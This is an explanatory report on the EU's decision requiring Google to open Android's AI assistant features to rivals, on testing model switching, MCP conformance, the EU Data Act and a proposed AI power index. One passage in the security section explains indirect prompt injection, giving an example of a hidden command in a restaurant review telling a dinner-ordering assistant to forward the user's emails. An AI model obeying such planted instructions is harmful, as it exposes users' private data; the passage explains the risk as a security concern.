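Other parts may be harder to check. The April draft often told Google to open a particular API, while the final decision more often describes what a rival must be able to do. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) regards this change as a loss, because outsiders can call a documented API and compare its behaviour with the documentation. To check an outcome, the Commission has to test whether a rival's assistant performs as well as Gemini.

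An outcome standard would, however, catch problems that a conformance test misses, if somebody tested for them. An API can follow its written specification, and so pass a conformance test, but still be too slow to order dinner with. Publishing a set of standard tasks alongside the API documentation would let rivals check both conformance and outcomes.

Google must report its progress to the Commission every month, according to Nibeaudeau. The draft would have required Google to supply a publishable version of every report, but Wolters Kluwer found that the final decision automatically requires one only for the final report on each feature. For the other reports, Google must supply one only if the Commission asks. Developers will therefore have fewer chances to notice a problem early and complain. The Open Markets Institute, which supported the draft, had asked for a simple way to escalate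 complaints.

### Certification

An assistant that can read personal data and operate other apps could do serious damage, so Google may set privacy, security and integrity conditions for the five sensitive features. These conditions must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Both Google and independent certifiers will assess applications.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
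|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for consultation |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

Each application must receive a decision within four weeks. A developer that applied on the first day would have an answer by 29 May 2027, about nine weeks before the features must be available. The last two dates are the latest allowed, and Google must comply sooner if the Android version comes out earlier. They are later than the dates in the draft, which would have required most of the changes by 1 January 2027.

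All three action features are on the restricted list. An uncertified assistant could receive the request for dinner but could not place the order unless the user overrode the restriction. Certification therefore matters as much to a rival as interoperability.

Wolters Kluwer objects that Google judges its own competitors. The conditions may require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and neither phrase comes with a test. Google also approves the outside certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. In a 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who could benefit from interoperability.

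In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, complain that Google has too little control because an outside certifier could approve an assistant without Google's oversight. They want Google and phone makers to make the final decision on each approval, suspension and withdrawal.

Both descriptions can be accurate, since Google may choose the certifiers without controlling each decision they make. Certification is reasonable because an assistant that can send messages and spend money poses different risks from a pair of headphones. That difference helps explain why the Commission treated Google differently from Apple. But the conditions need numerical thresholds. For example, the terms could specify a set of attacks and the share that an assistant must resist, and Gemini could take the same test. The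 February draft will show whether Google proposes anything like this.

### The security objections

In Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that AI assistants already have safe access to Android's capabilities because phone makers vet the assistants. They add that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Those apps normally run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach on the rest of the phone.

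Kleidermacher and Liderman's most serious complaint is that any app could ask for live data from the microphone, camera and screen without certification, because that data is not on the restricted list. Malware authors would value continuous access. The Commission answers that rivals get this data under the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google. Google can therefore tighten the conditions, as long as Gemini has to meet them too. The Commission's answer doesn't fully address the complaint, because a scammer can persuade someone to consent.

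The override that Kleidermacher and Liderman describe lets users give even the restricted features to an uncertified app. This protects users' choice if Google wrongly refuses a good assistant, but a scammer could also phone users and persuade them to give those features to a malicious app.

Certified assistants are also at risk of indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or message and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. An assistant ordering dinner might read a restaurant review containing a hidden command to forward the user's emails. Gemini faces the same risk, but opening the system to more assistants gives attackers more targets, some of them from developers with less money for security.

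Twelve security specialists signed Kleidermacher and Liderman's post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, which gives them relevant expertise and a possible commercial interest in certification. Apple (2026) warned in its response to the draft that voice activation could record people by accident. Apple has an interest too, because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone.

For wake words, the evidence favours opening the system. Google's restriction had forced Home Assistant to use a less private method of listening. Under the decision, the low-power chip will do the first stage of listening for the app too, inside an isolated process that cannot send audio until it detects the wake word. This privacy argument does not extend to screen automation, where a rival gains a new power.

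EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (April 2026) proposed giving every app basic access and reserving deep access for those certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The final decision moved some way towards this by adding certification for five features. Kleidermacher and Liderman still see a conflict between the two laws, because the DMA opens powerful functions to more companies while the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to minimise a device's exposure to attack.

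### Innovation and the comparison with a utility

In its comments on the April draft, ITIF (2026) objected that the Commission was using a rule about operating systems to promote competition in AI, a separate market that did not need it. ITIF pointed out that Samsung phones already come with Perplexity's assistant, which has its own wake phrase. But Perplexity needed an agreement with Samsung, and a developer without one could not offer the same function. Article 6(7) also supports the Commission, because it expressly covers features that the gatekeeper makes available to its own services.

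ITIF's objection about incentives is stronger. Google has to pay for developing a new function, share it on the day its own services get it, and charge nothing. ITIF says this turns Google's work into "white label" products for others to sell under their own names, and compares the system to the regulation of a public utility. Rivals could also lose out if they build on a new function that turns out to be a failure. But the only Google models the obligation covers are the small ones built into Android, not the much larger ones that Gemini uses in Google's data centres.

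ITIF would require only as much interoperability as an equally efficient competitor needs to compete. For the dinner order, this would probably lead to much the same result as the Commission's standard, because even an excellent assistant needs all four stages. The two standards would differ over smaller disadvantages, such as a half-second delay that few customers would notice.

ITIF also predicts shorter battery life if more apps run in the background. However, Home Assistant's app used more power to listen for wake words because it could not access the efficient chip, which suggests that granting access could reduce battery drain in that case. Five assistants running at once could still drain a battery faster than one, even if each had the same access as Gemini.

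Scott Morton expects the rules to encourage innovation, because a start-up that knows it can reach European phone users is a better investment. She compares the closed functions with the exclusive deals that helped Google keep its search monopoly, and argues that preventing a monopoly is easier than breaking one up ten years later. She acknowledges that competition among assistants may be stronger than it was in search when Google signed those deals. Her paper assessed the April draft, and her prediction that it would prevent a monopoly depended on the Commission adopting and enforcing it as written. The later deadlines and the new certification process make that prediction less certain.

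In June 2026 Apple held back its new AI version of Siri from iPhones in the EU and blamed the DMA, which is some evidence that the law can delay products. Scott Morton replies that Apple may lose customers to Android if it waits too long. She says the privacy argument fails because users are asking for an assistant that can read their emails and Apple can set standards for its developers. That is a good argument for letting users choose, but it does not show that Apple could check every developer well enough.

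The new Siri also affects any count of independent assistants. According to press reports that Scott Morton cites, Apple will base its next models on Gemini and pay Google about 1 billion US dollars a year. She wants a separate investigation of that agreement. Counting the companies whose assistants are built into the two main phone systems would give two, Apple and Google, but counting the companies behind those assistants' models would give only Google.

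### How to measure parity

Google did not have to open any of the features in 2026, so nobody can yet measure the decision's effects. But researchers can measure the gap between Gemini and its rivals now and repeat the measurement after August 2027.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functions available | Share of the 11 features that a rival can use | The features are not equally important |
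| Task success | Share of a fixed set of tasks completed, compared with Gemini | The rival's model may be worse |
| Delay | Time from the end of the request to the finished task | Results depend on the phone and the network |
| Consent steps | Screens and warnings between installation and the first finished task | Some warnings protect users |
| Energy | Battery used per day and per task | More assistants use more power |
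| Certification | Applications accepted, refused and pending, with the time each took | Developers may not apply if they expect a refusal |

Task success is a better main measure than the share of functions available because it covers every stage of a task. The share of functions is the easiest of these measures to calculate, but it is also the easiest to misread. An uncertified assistant could have six of the 11 features, or 55 per cent, and still be unable to order dinner.

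Suppose Gemini completes 90 per cent of tasks and a rival 72 per cent. Android's restrictions might explain the difference, or the rival's model might be worse. To find out, engineers could run Gemini as an ordinary installed app that can use only the functions open to rivals. If that version completed 81 per cent, limited access would explain nine of the 18 points and the rival's weaknesses the other nine. Google would have to build this version, but an independent laboratory could run the test.

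The sample needs to be large. With 100 independent attempts for each version of Gemini, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the nine-point gap would run from about −1 to 19 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 attempts each, the interval would run from about 6 to 12 points.

The tests should also cover both cheap and expensive phones. Scott Morton points out that an assistant designed to run mainly on the phone will perform poorly on weak hardware, while one that relies on remote servers will leave powerful hardware unused. If a rival falls behind Gemini on only one type of phone, the cause may be a poor match with the hardware rather than a restriction by Google.

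The number of consent steps for a rival assistant should be compared with the number for Gemini, since a target of zero would remove useful warnings. If Gemini needs two screens before it can read messages and a rival needs seven, Google should have to explain the extra five. Researchers could also test whether users understand what they have agreed to, because quick consent has little value if they do not.

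Certification figures have to include unfinished applications. If ten developers apply and Google or a certifier accepts six, refuses one and returns three as incomplete, the acceptance rate is 86 per cent of decided applications but 60 per cent of all applications. The Commission should publish both figures, along with the number of suspensions and successful appeals. To test Google's warnings, it should also record security incidents per million users for certified assistants, uncertified assistants and Gemini.

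Google has appealed both July decisions to the EU's General Court, which could still change the requirements. Google confirmed the appeals to Telecompaper (*Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*) and argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)). The suspension request reported in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) concerns the search data. An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google still has to prepare Android for 2027.

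Even full parity might not change which assistant people use. The decision leaves phone makers free to preinstall an assistant and to sell the default position, and many users may never try another one. Researchers should compare rivals' shares on phones where Gemini is the default with their shares on phones where it is not. If rivals perform as well as Gemini in the tests but gain users only where Gemini is not the default, the default position is probably holding them back.

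## Replacing one model with another: how to test it

Someone who dislikes the assistant on their phone can install another, even if Android gives it less access. A company that has built a product on an AI model would have to move much more to switch models. Colville (2026) argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that easy switching restrains providers, because customers they treat badly can leave. But customers seldom know whether they can switch until they try.

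Suppose an online furniture shop uses a closed model to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. The provider raises its price, and the shop considers moving to a rival's model. Six things have to carry over to the new model.

| What has to carry over | Where the shop would find it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | The code that calls the provider's API | The new API lacks a function or names it differently |
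| Connections to tools | Between the assistant and the order system | The new model picks the wrong tool or fills in the wrong details |
| Prompts (standing instructions to the model) | The shop's own files | The wording suits the old model's habits |
| Fine-tuning | The old provider's computers | The shop can reuse its training examples but not the adapted model |
| Stored memory and logs | The provider's database or the shop's | The export is incomplete, or the new model copies old mistakes |
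| Quality of results | Only in test results | A good average hides failures on refunds |

The request format is often the easiest part. Many providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, and *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that can use any model offered this way. The shop might need to change little more than an internet address and a password. The new model could then receive the shop's requests, but the shop would still have to test whether it can do the work.

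### What the Model Context Protocol covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A *server* offers tools, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", and a *client* inside the AI application uses them. MCP specifies how the client requests a list of tools, how the server describes each one, and how the client calls a tool and gets the result. A company with three AI applications and ten business systems might need 30 separate connectors without a shared standard, but with MCP it needs three clients and ten servers.

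MCP doesn't cover the connection between the application and the model. If the shop keeps its application and changes only the model, its MCP connections can stay as they are. The new model still has to interpret the tool descriptions correctly and select suitable tools.

Anthropic created MCP and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) started with MCP, Block's goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic, the donation did not change MCP's governance, so the project's maintainers still run it.

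Most developers build Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and servers with a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code. *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, October 2025) proposed rating these kits because users had no standard way to find out which features each one supported. The ratings depend partly on conformance tests, which check a kit against the specification. According to the MCP documentation, a Tier 1 kit must pass all the tests and a Tier 2 kit 80 per cent of them, while Tier 3 has no minimum. No tier requires experimental features or extensions.

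The specification is written in English, so SDK teams can interpret the same sentence differently when they code it. A later Model Context Protocol proposal therefore required a test, or a documented reason for not having one, for every "must" and "should" in a new technical proposal. The programme of AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), a developers' conference, describes the specification of 28 July 2026 as the first to require such tests. It also announced a hosted service that checks clients and servers already in use, since developers can introduce faults even when the SDK is correct.

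The tests are still changing. Pkg Stats' *MCP Conformance Test Framework* shows that version 0.1.16 of the test software came with a warning that it was unstable. A score of 100 per cent covers only the requirements that have a test, and the July rule applies to new proposals.

### Why two products can pass and still fail together

A conformance test checks one product at a time, while an interoperability test checks whether two products complete a task together. The furniture shop needs an interoperability test because several problems appear only when a particular client connects to a particular server.

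Elicitation, an optional feature of MCP, lets a server request more information from the user. The shop's refund server might use it to have an employee confirm any refund above €200. If the new application's client doesn't support elicitation, these refunds will fail, even though both products follow the specification.

Partial support makes this more likely. Suppose a standard has 100 features, and a client and a server each support 80. If no feature is missing from both, they share only 60.

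Products can also exchange valid messages but interpret them differently. Suppose the refund tool expects an amount in cents, but its description labels it only "amount". A model refunding €45 may send 45, and the customer gets 45 cents. The message has the right format, so no conformance test would catch the mistake.

Standards bodies still have a good reason to rely on conformance tests. Five clients and 20 servers need 25 conformance tests, but testing every pair would take 100, and the number of pairs grows quickly as products are added. The shop has only a few pairs, so it can test them all.

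Two models may use the same tools differently even when every connection works. Suppose a customer tells a shop that a table arrived with a scratch. One model issues a refund immediately, while another asks for a photograph and offers a replacement. Both have called the tools correctly, but the shop may accept only one of these responses.

### A migration at Verint

The software company Verint had to replace a model in a product much like the shop's assistant. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the product, which answers 5.3 million questions a month, mostly for call-centre staff. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired. Verint has had to make such a change about every 12 months, for every product built on the retiring model.

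Eleven models passed Verint's checks on cost, bias, licensing and data location. The system needs answers in XML, a fixed format, and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models could not produce it consistently. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding a few correctly formatted examples to the prompt fixed it. Verint eventually chose Qwen3-32B, which an analyst testing only the original prompt would have wrongly rejected.

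Casey and colleagues then compared the remaining models with Claude 3 Haiku. They dropped three because their answers might have been no better than Haiku's, and a fourth because it was too slow. On Verint's own questions, Qwen3-32B's share of correct answers was an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than Haiku's (90 per cent interval 4.2 to 16.2). It was also faster and cheaper, and was the only finalist available in all the regions Verint needed. It could not process files, so Verint chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for that work.

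The team tried five new versions of the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, some written by hand and some with automatic tools. Surprisingly, none was clearly better than the prompt written for Claude. One version from an Amazon tool lowered accuracy on a public test by about 3 points. The test sets were small, so the team may have missed modest gains.

Verint's result is encouraging, but Verint was replacing an old, small model with newer ones. A customer leaving the best model on the market would have less room for error. Verint's system also only answered questions from documents it had been given, and the tests did not cover agents that take actions such as issuing refunds.

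### Moving prompts between models

Other studies have found that the effect of moving a prompt to another model depends heavily on the prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on others. The prompt for a model called Jev improved the performance of all seven other models. The prompt for Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, made five others perform worse.

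*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 per cent when a model received a prompt optimised for another. Moving a prompt from model A to model B could also have a different effect from moving one from B to A. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompt.

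Shortened prompts also vary in how well they transfer between models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts to the minimum a model needed. Prompts shortened for Google's Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7 per cent, but prompts shortened for several of those five failed on at least one other model.

These results suggest the shop should start with its existing prompt and change it only where tests show a problem. It should also keep the untuned version of the prompt, which may transfer better to the new model than the tuned one.

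Format failures can occur even when both models come from the same provider. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tested several versions of Claude on the same programming tasks. One wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data that the receiving program was not written to handle. Overall correctness scores would not have shown these changes. The study was small and manual, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

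### Moving conversations and agents

A business may change models while a customer is halfway through a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a switch by having one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last. It compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply, using nine models and 200 conversations from each of two tests.

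On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, switching models partway through the conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Of the 72 possible switches, 18 had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, apparently because it continued the stronger model's careful format. Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse when GPT-5-nano had written the earlier replies. Khraishi and colleagues recommend a "handoff regression" test, in which a company replays old conversations through the new model before switching.

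A new model that is given its predecessor's history can also pick up its habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues' *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) tested agents on linked series of tasks, such as planning a trip or buying products that had to fit together, and replaced the model partway through while keeping the history. A small model that normally searched for products with a few words wrote more detailed searches after reading a larger model's history. A larger model checked its work less often after inheriting the small model's history.

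| Change of model | Later tasks completed with the full history | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Small model to large model | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Large model to small model | 28.6% | 14.7% |

A summary removes much of the old model's style but also some useful information. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest summarising the weaker model's history and passing on the stronger model's in full. Even with a summary, the large model did worse than when it handled every task itself. So although the shop needs a complete export of its logs for its records, that export may not be the best thing to give the new model.

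The software around a model can affect performance as much as the model itself. Fischer and colleagues report that replacing OpenAI's o3 with the newer GPT-5 improved a general-purpose agent's results by about 3 per cent on AstaBench, a set of scientific tasks. Three specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with the models their makers had built them around. A company with a carefully tuned agent may therefore find it harder to switch models than one with a simple chatbot, even if the new model scores better on public tests.

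Some measured changes are small. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested how often agents followed their rules under pressure. Switching between three open-weight models changed the rate by at most 3.3 points. Whether that matters depends on which rules the agents break. A shop could tolerate a few more overlong replies, but probably not a few more refunds to the wrong people.

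### What the EU Data Act requires

The EU's Data Act gives the shop some help in leaving its provider by setting rules for switching between "data processing services". It is separate from the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The Data Act's text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, treats two kinds of service differently.

For basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, the old provider must take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence" with the new service. This roughly means that the same input should produce a comparable result for the features both services share. The old provider must provide information, documentation and technical support, but it isn't responsible for how well the new service works.

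For other services, including most software, the old provider must offer open interfaces free of charge. If the EU has not published a common standard, the provider must also export the customer's data on request in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. It need not hand over trade secrets or develop new technology. Services mostly custom-built for one customer are exempt from some of these duties.

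| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Notice before the switch begins | At most two months |
| Transition, during which the old service continues | 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider justifies why 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Time to retrieve data afterwards | At least 30 days |
| Switching charges | No more than cost until 12 January 2027, then none |

A switch should therefore take at most about three months in an ordinary case and nine in a difficult one, although the customer may extend the transition once. These limits bind the provider but don't help the shop's own engineers rewrite and test its software any faster.

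Ending switching charges will not remove every cost of leaving a provider. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is still unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only have its data moved. It says it is also unclear which related fees providers may still charge after January, and how much help they must give to meet the functional equivalence requirement.

### Are hosted AI models covered?

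The Data Act covers services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of adjustable computing resources, but it doesn't mention hosted AI models by name. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that an API businesses pay for by the token probably qualifies, because they are in effect buying computing power. The case is even stronger for model platforms on a large cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock.

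A consumer chatbot probably falls outside the Act because its users pay for answers, not for computing resources they can configure. Gauci notes that the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) excludes music streaming on the same grounds, because customers pay for music. The FAQ is informal, however, and states that it does not represent the Commission's official position. The law firm Latham & Watkins treats the coverage of AI as an open question, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle it.

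If the API the shop uses is covered, the shop should be able to export its data. But the Act requires functional equivalence only for infrastructure, so it does not guarantee that a new model will handle refunds as well as the old one. Gauci also finds no way to obtain a model's weights under the Act, so the shop would probably have to leave its fine-tuned model behind and train the new one on its original examples.

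Changes to the Act are under negotiation. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would exempt smaller providers and custom-made services from some of the switching rules, according to the European Commission. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the exemption for custom-made services would not cover infrastructure.

The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that this is not yet law, unlike the package's AI provisions, which took effect in July. It expected the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February 2027. That date may slip because the Parliament's largest group has since fallen out over the package and negotiations there have paused, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' federation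 Svenskt Näringsliv. Until the institutions agree, the January deadline for ending switching charges still applies.

### Five tests, in order

The shop can save money by starting with the cheapest test and rejecting unsuitable models early.

1. Interface: send a few hundred saved requests to the new API. Check the format of the answers, the error messages and every function the shop uses.
2. Joint operation: connect the new model to a copy of the order system and run whole tasks, from the customer's message to the refund. Include conversations that the old model began.
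3. Task quality: give both models the same tasks and compare the results. Decide beforehand how much worse the new model may be.
4. Data export: request everything from the old provider, load it into the new system and look for missing records. A file that arrives on time but that nobody can use is a failure.
5. Timed trial migration: move a small share of customers to the new model, then move them back. Record the days, staff hours, cost and failures.

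The third test requires some statistics. Suppose the old model passes 900 of 1,000 tasks and the new one passes 880, so the new model is 2 points worse in the sample. If each model had faced its own random sample of tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would be

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pass rates of the old and new models and $n$ is the number of tasks for each. With rates of 0.90 and 0.88, that gives −2.0 ± 2.7, or from −4.7 to +0.7 points.

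The new model passes if the shop has decided to tolerate a loss of up to 5 points, because the whole interval lies above −5, but it fails if the tolerance is 3 points. It might really be less than 3 points worse, but 1,000 tasks are not enough to show that. If the pass rates stayed the same, the shop would need about 7,500 tasks for each model.

Both models faced the same tasks, so the shop can do better by pairing the results:

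| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 860 | 40 |
| Old model fails | 20 | 80 |

Only the 60 tasks on which the models differ affect the comparison. The interval narrows to between −3.5 and −0.5 points. The new model now passes a 4-point tolerance as well as the 5-point one, but still fails the 3-point one. It is also probably slightly worse than the old model, which was unclear from the first calculation. If these rates held, the shop would need about 2,300 tasks to show that the new model meets the 3-point tolerance.

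Pairing also gives the shop a list of the 40 tasks that only the old model could do. If the new model failed most of them by writing clumsy replies, a better prompt may fix the problem. If it sent refunds to the wrong people, the shop should reject it regardless of its average score. The shop could set a separate, stricter limit on refund errors before the test begins. Verint similarly distinguished between kinds of failure, treating "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer.

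Automatic marking can make two models look more alike than they are. Casey and colleagues compared several automatic checks with human judgements. On Verint's own questions, the best check marked about 90 per cent of correct answers as correct, but also about 38 per cent of wrong ones. At those error rates, a real gap of 2 points between models would be measured as about 1.1. The shop should have people mark a sample of the answers and correct the results for the checker's mistakes, as Verint did.

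The fifth test gives a figure for the switching cost. If switching costs €40,000 and the new model saves €2,000 a month, the shop needs 20 months to recover its money. If it has to replace models about once a year, as Verint does, it will replace the new model before recovering the money. That may help explain why so many customers stay with closed models when open ones cost much less.

The trial also shows how long the shop would need to switch models in an emergency. Customers of Fable 5 had no useful warning before they lost access in June. A company that needs six weeks to switch could avoid a price rise planned for next year, but it would have no replacement ready if its provider cut it off without warning. To assess how much power a provider has over its customers, an analyst should therefore ask how many other models have passed these tests and how quickly each could take over.

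### Are open-weight models good enough as fallbacks?

An open-weight model is an attractive fallback because nobody can withdraw a copy that the shop already holds. The copy also stays the same, so old test results remain useful. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that code from a hosted Claude model passed every test one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider. The cause could also be chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The shop could not inspect the provider's computers to find out.

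Verint's choice of Qwen3-32B shows that an open-weight model can be more than a fallback. Fischer and colleagues also had good results with open-weight models on a narrow task, answering 199 questions about scientific papers. One model answered 39 per cent correctly on its own and 87 per cent with their search and reading tools. The tools also helped a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

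Replacing a model is harder when the work is broader. On AstaBench, which also covers coding and data analysis, the best open-weight system scored 11.1 per cent overall, against 53.0 per cent for the top system, which the benchmark's makers built. That system combined five specialised agents and several models, so the comparison isn't purely between models. Newer open-weight models may also have closed some of the gap. Even so, a model that is good enough for customer questions may not be good enough for complicated research.

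A fallback can have a looser standard than a permanent replacement. A model that passed 840 of the shop's 1,000 tasks would fail both the 3-point and the 5-point tolerance. If the shop could accept a loss of 10 points for two weeks, the model would pass, since the lower end of the interval is about −8.9 points. The shop could also have employees handle all refunds during that time.

The shop has to arrange computers for the fallback in advance. A hosting company could refuse service, but several companies can run the same weights, so the shop could make agreements with two of them. Sending 1 per cent of ordinary requests to the fallback would show whether it still works after each change to the shop's software.

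### Do standards entrench their authors?

Standards make it easier to switch models, but they can also strengthen the companies that write them. The Agentic AI Foundation's top membership tier includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The Stack reports that each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". Small businesses and developers are unlikely to pay that much.

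The large companies could favour features that suit their own products, and have those products ready before anyone else. Anthropic staff are also still among MCP's leading maintainers, including Paul Carleton, who gave the talk on conformance testing at the September conference. The people who know the protocol best are an obvious choice to maintain it, but the donation did not by itself make MCP independent of Anthropic.

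The members are also rivals, which makes it harder for any one of them to shape the standard to its own advantage, but they have less reason to protect companies outside the group. The specification is public, so a small developer can build a compatible product without paying for membership and use the conformance tests to show that the product works.

OpenAI's request format is a clearer example of dependence on one company, because OpenAI can change the format without asking the firms that copied it. But the copying has also made it easier for rivals to win OpenAI's customers, who can avoid much of the work of rewriting their code if the new provider accepts the same requests.

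A standard also doesn't require companies to open their products. Colville counts 29 Google products around the company's Gemini assistant and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, and says many of them steer users towards the company's own services. If a product has no MCP server, or has one with fewer functions than the owner's assistant can use, a rival assistant can follow the protocol perfectly and still be unable to complete the task.

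Researchers could test the objection by using public records to check how many of MCP's maintainers work for each company, whose proposals the maintainers accept, and how long outsiders take to support a new feature after its authors do. If small developers regularly needed a year to support features that Anthropic or OpenAI supported on the first day, the standard would be giving its authors a real advantage.

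## Combining the measures: the AI Power Disparity Index and a competition dashboard

An AI system can look concentrated on one measure and open on another. One developer might have a tenth of the market and share none of its decision-making, while another has half the market but publishes its weights. To say which system is more concentrated, an analyst has to combine the measures. The AI Power Disparity Index would combine many kinds of power in one framework, while a dashboard proposed in November 2026 would report six measures separately.

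### Power between pairs of actors

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues from a 2025 conference on AI ethics, treats power as a relationship between two actors. It builds on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The index would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society (the public and the organisations that represent it), the technology sector and government.

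The index would describe actor A's power over actor B in six dimensions. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 off the market is a useful test, with the US government as A and Anthropic as B.

| Dimension | Meaning | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Legal authority over exports |
| Means | How A uses them | An order to cut off foreign nationals |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Whom Anthropic serves |
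| Degree | How much A changes the chance that B acts | From unlikely to certain |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to exert influence | Some federal agencies lost Mythos 5 |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply | Nearly three weeks without Fable 5 customers |

Degree is the easiest dimension to write as a formula:

$$\text{degree} = P(\text{B acts} \mid \text{A intervenes}) - P(\text{B acts} \mid \text{A does not})$$

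If there was a 5 per cent chance that Anthropic would have withdrawn Fable 5 that week anyway, and the order made it certain, the degree was 0.95. A request that raised the chance from 5 to 20 per cent would have had a degree of only 0.15. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the order, so an analyst has to estimate the initial chance.

Dahl's framework also includes domain, the number of other actors subject to A's power. Kim and colleagues capture this by counting relationships. Four groups have 12 relationships, because A's power over B is separate from B's power over A, and six dimensions for each relationship make 72 entries. They suggest that the final index could split the technology sector into ten actors, which would make 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries in total.

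The index would need to split the technology sector into individual companies to measure concentration among AI developers. If it treated the sector as a single actor, it could show the sector gaining power over universities, but not whether three companies or three hundred held that power.

A more serious limitation is that the index covers only "episodic" power, which an actor has exercised. Kim and colleagues distinguish this from "dispositional" power, which an actor has whether or not it uses it. Much decision authority is dispositional, and people who depend on an AI system need to know about it before anybody exercises that authority. On 1 June 2026, for example, the US government could already have ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it had not done so. An index of episodic power might have recorded the government's legal authority as a base of power, but there would have been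 no episode from which to estimate the degree.

### What the index has measured so far

Kim and colleagues do not report any scores. The usual procedure for building an index has ten steps, and their paper covers the first, the theoretical framework. It does not specify how to scale each indicator, how to weight it or how to handle missing data.

The paper gives examples of what the index might measure. The technology sector's bases of power include money, data, computing power, capable models and expertise. Its means of exercising that power include funding academic research and hiring researchers away from universities. Academia's degree of power over the sector depends on how far companies adopt its teaching and research priorities. The paper also mentions counting press releases to measure an actor's means of influencing the political agenda, but acknowledges that this would not fully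 capture that influence.

The proposal for the AI Power Disparity Index recommends choosing the final indicators with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers are stable. Anonymity should make it easier for a campaigner to disagree with a well-known computer scientist. The plan includes employees of AI companies because they know the industry, but anonymity would not stop them from favouring indicators that make their employers look less powerful. The organisers could reduce this problem by publishing how each group of experts voted.

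The paper's one conclusion about the present is that the biggest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power. It infers this from falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. The investment supports the conclusion, but cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as easily spread power to universities and small firms. The conclusion may well be right, but showing that would require the index, which has not been built.

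It is also unclear whether the index would produce a single number. Kim and colleagues want an aggregate measure that the public can follow, but they call a single absolute measure of an actor's power "futile" because power is a relationship between two actors. They also warn that the dimensions of power may not be comparable. As a compromise, they plan to produce a power profile for each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors, and a written report on the details.

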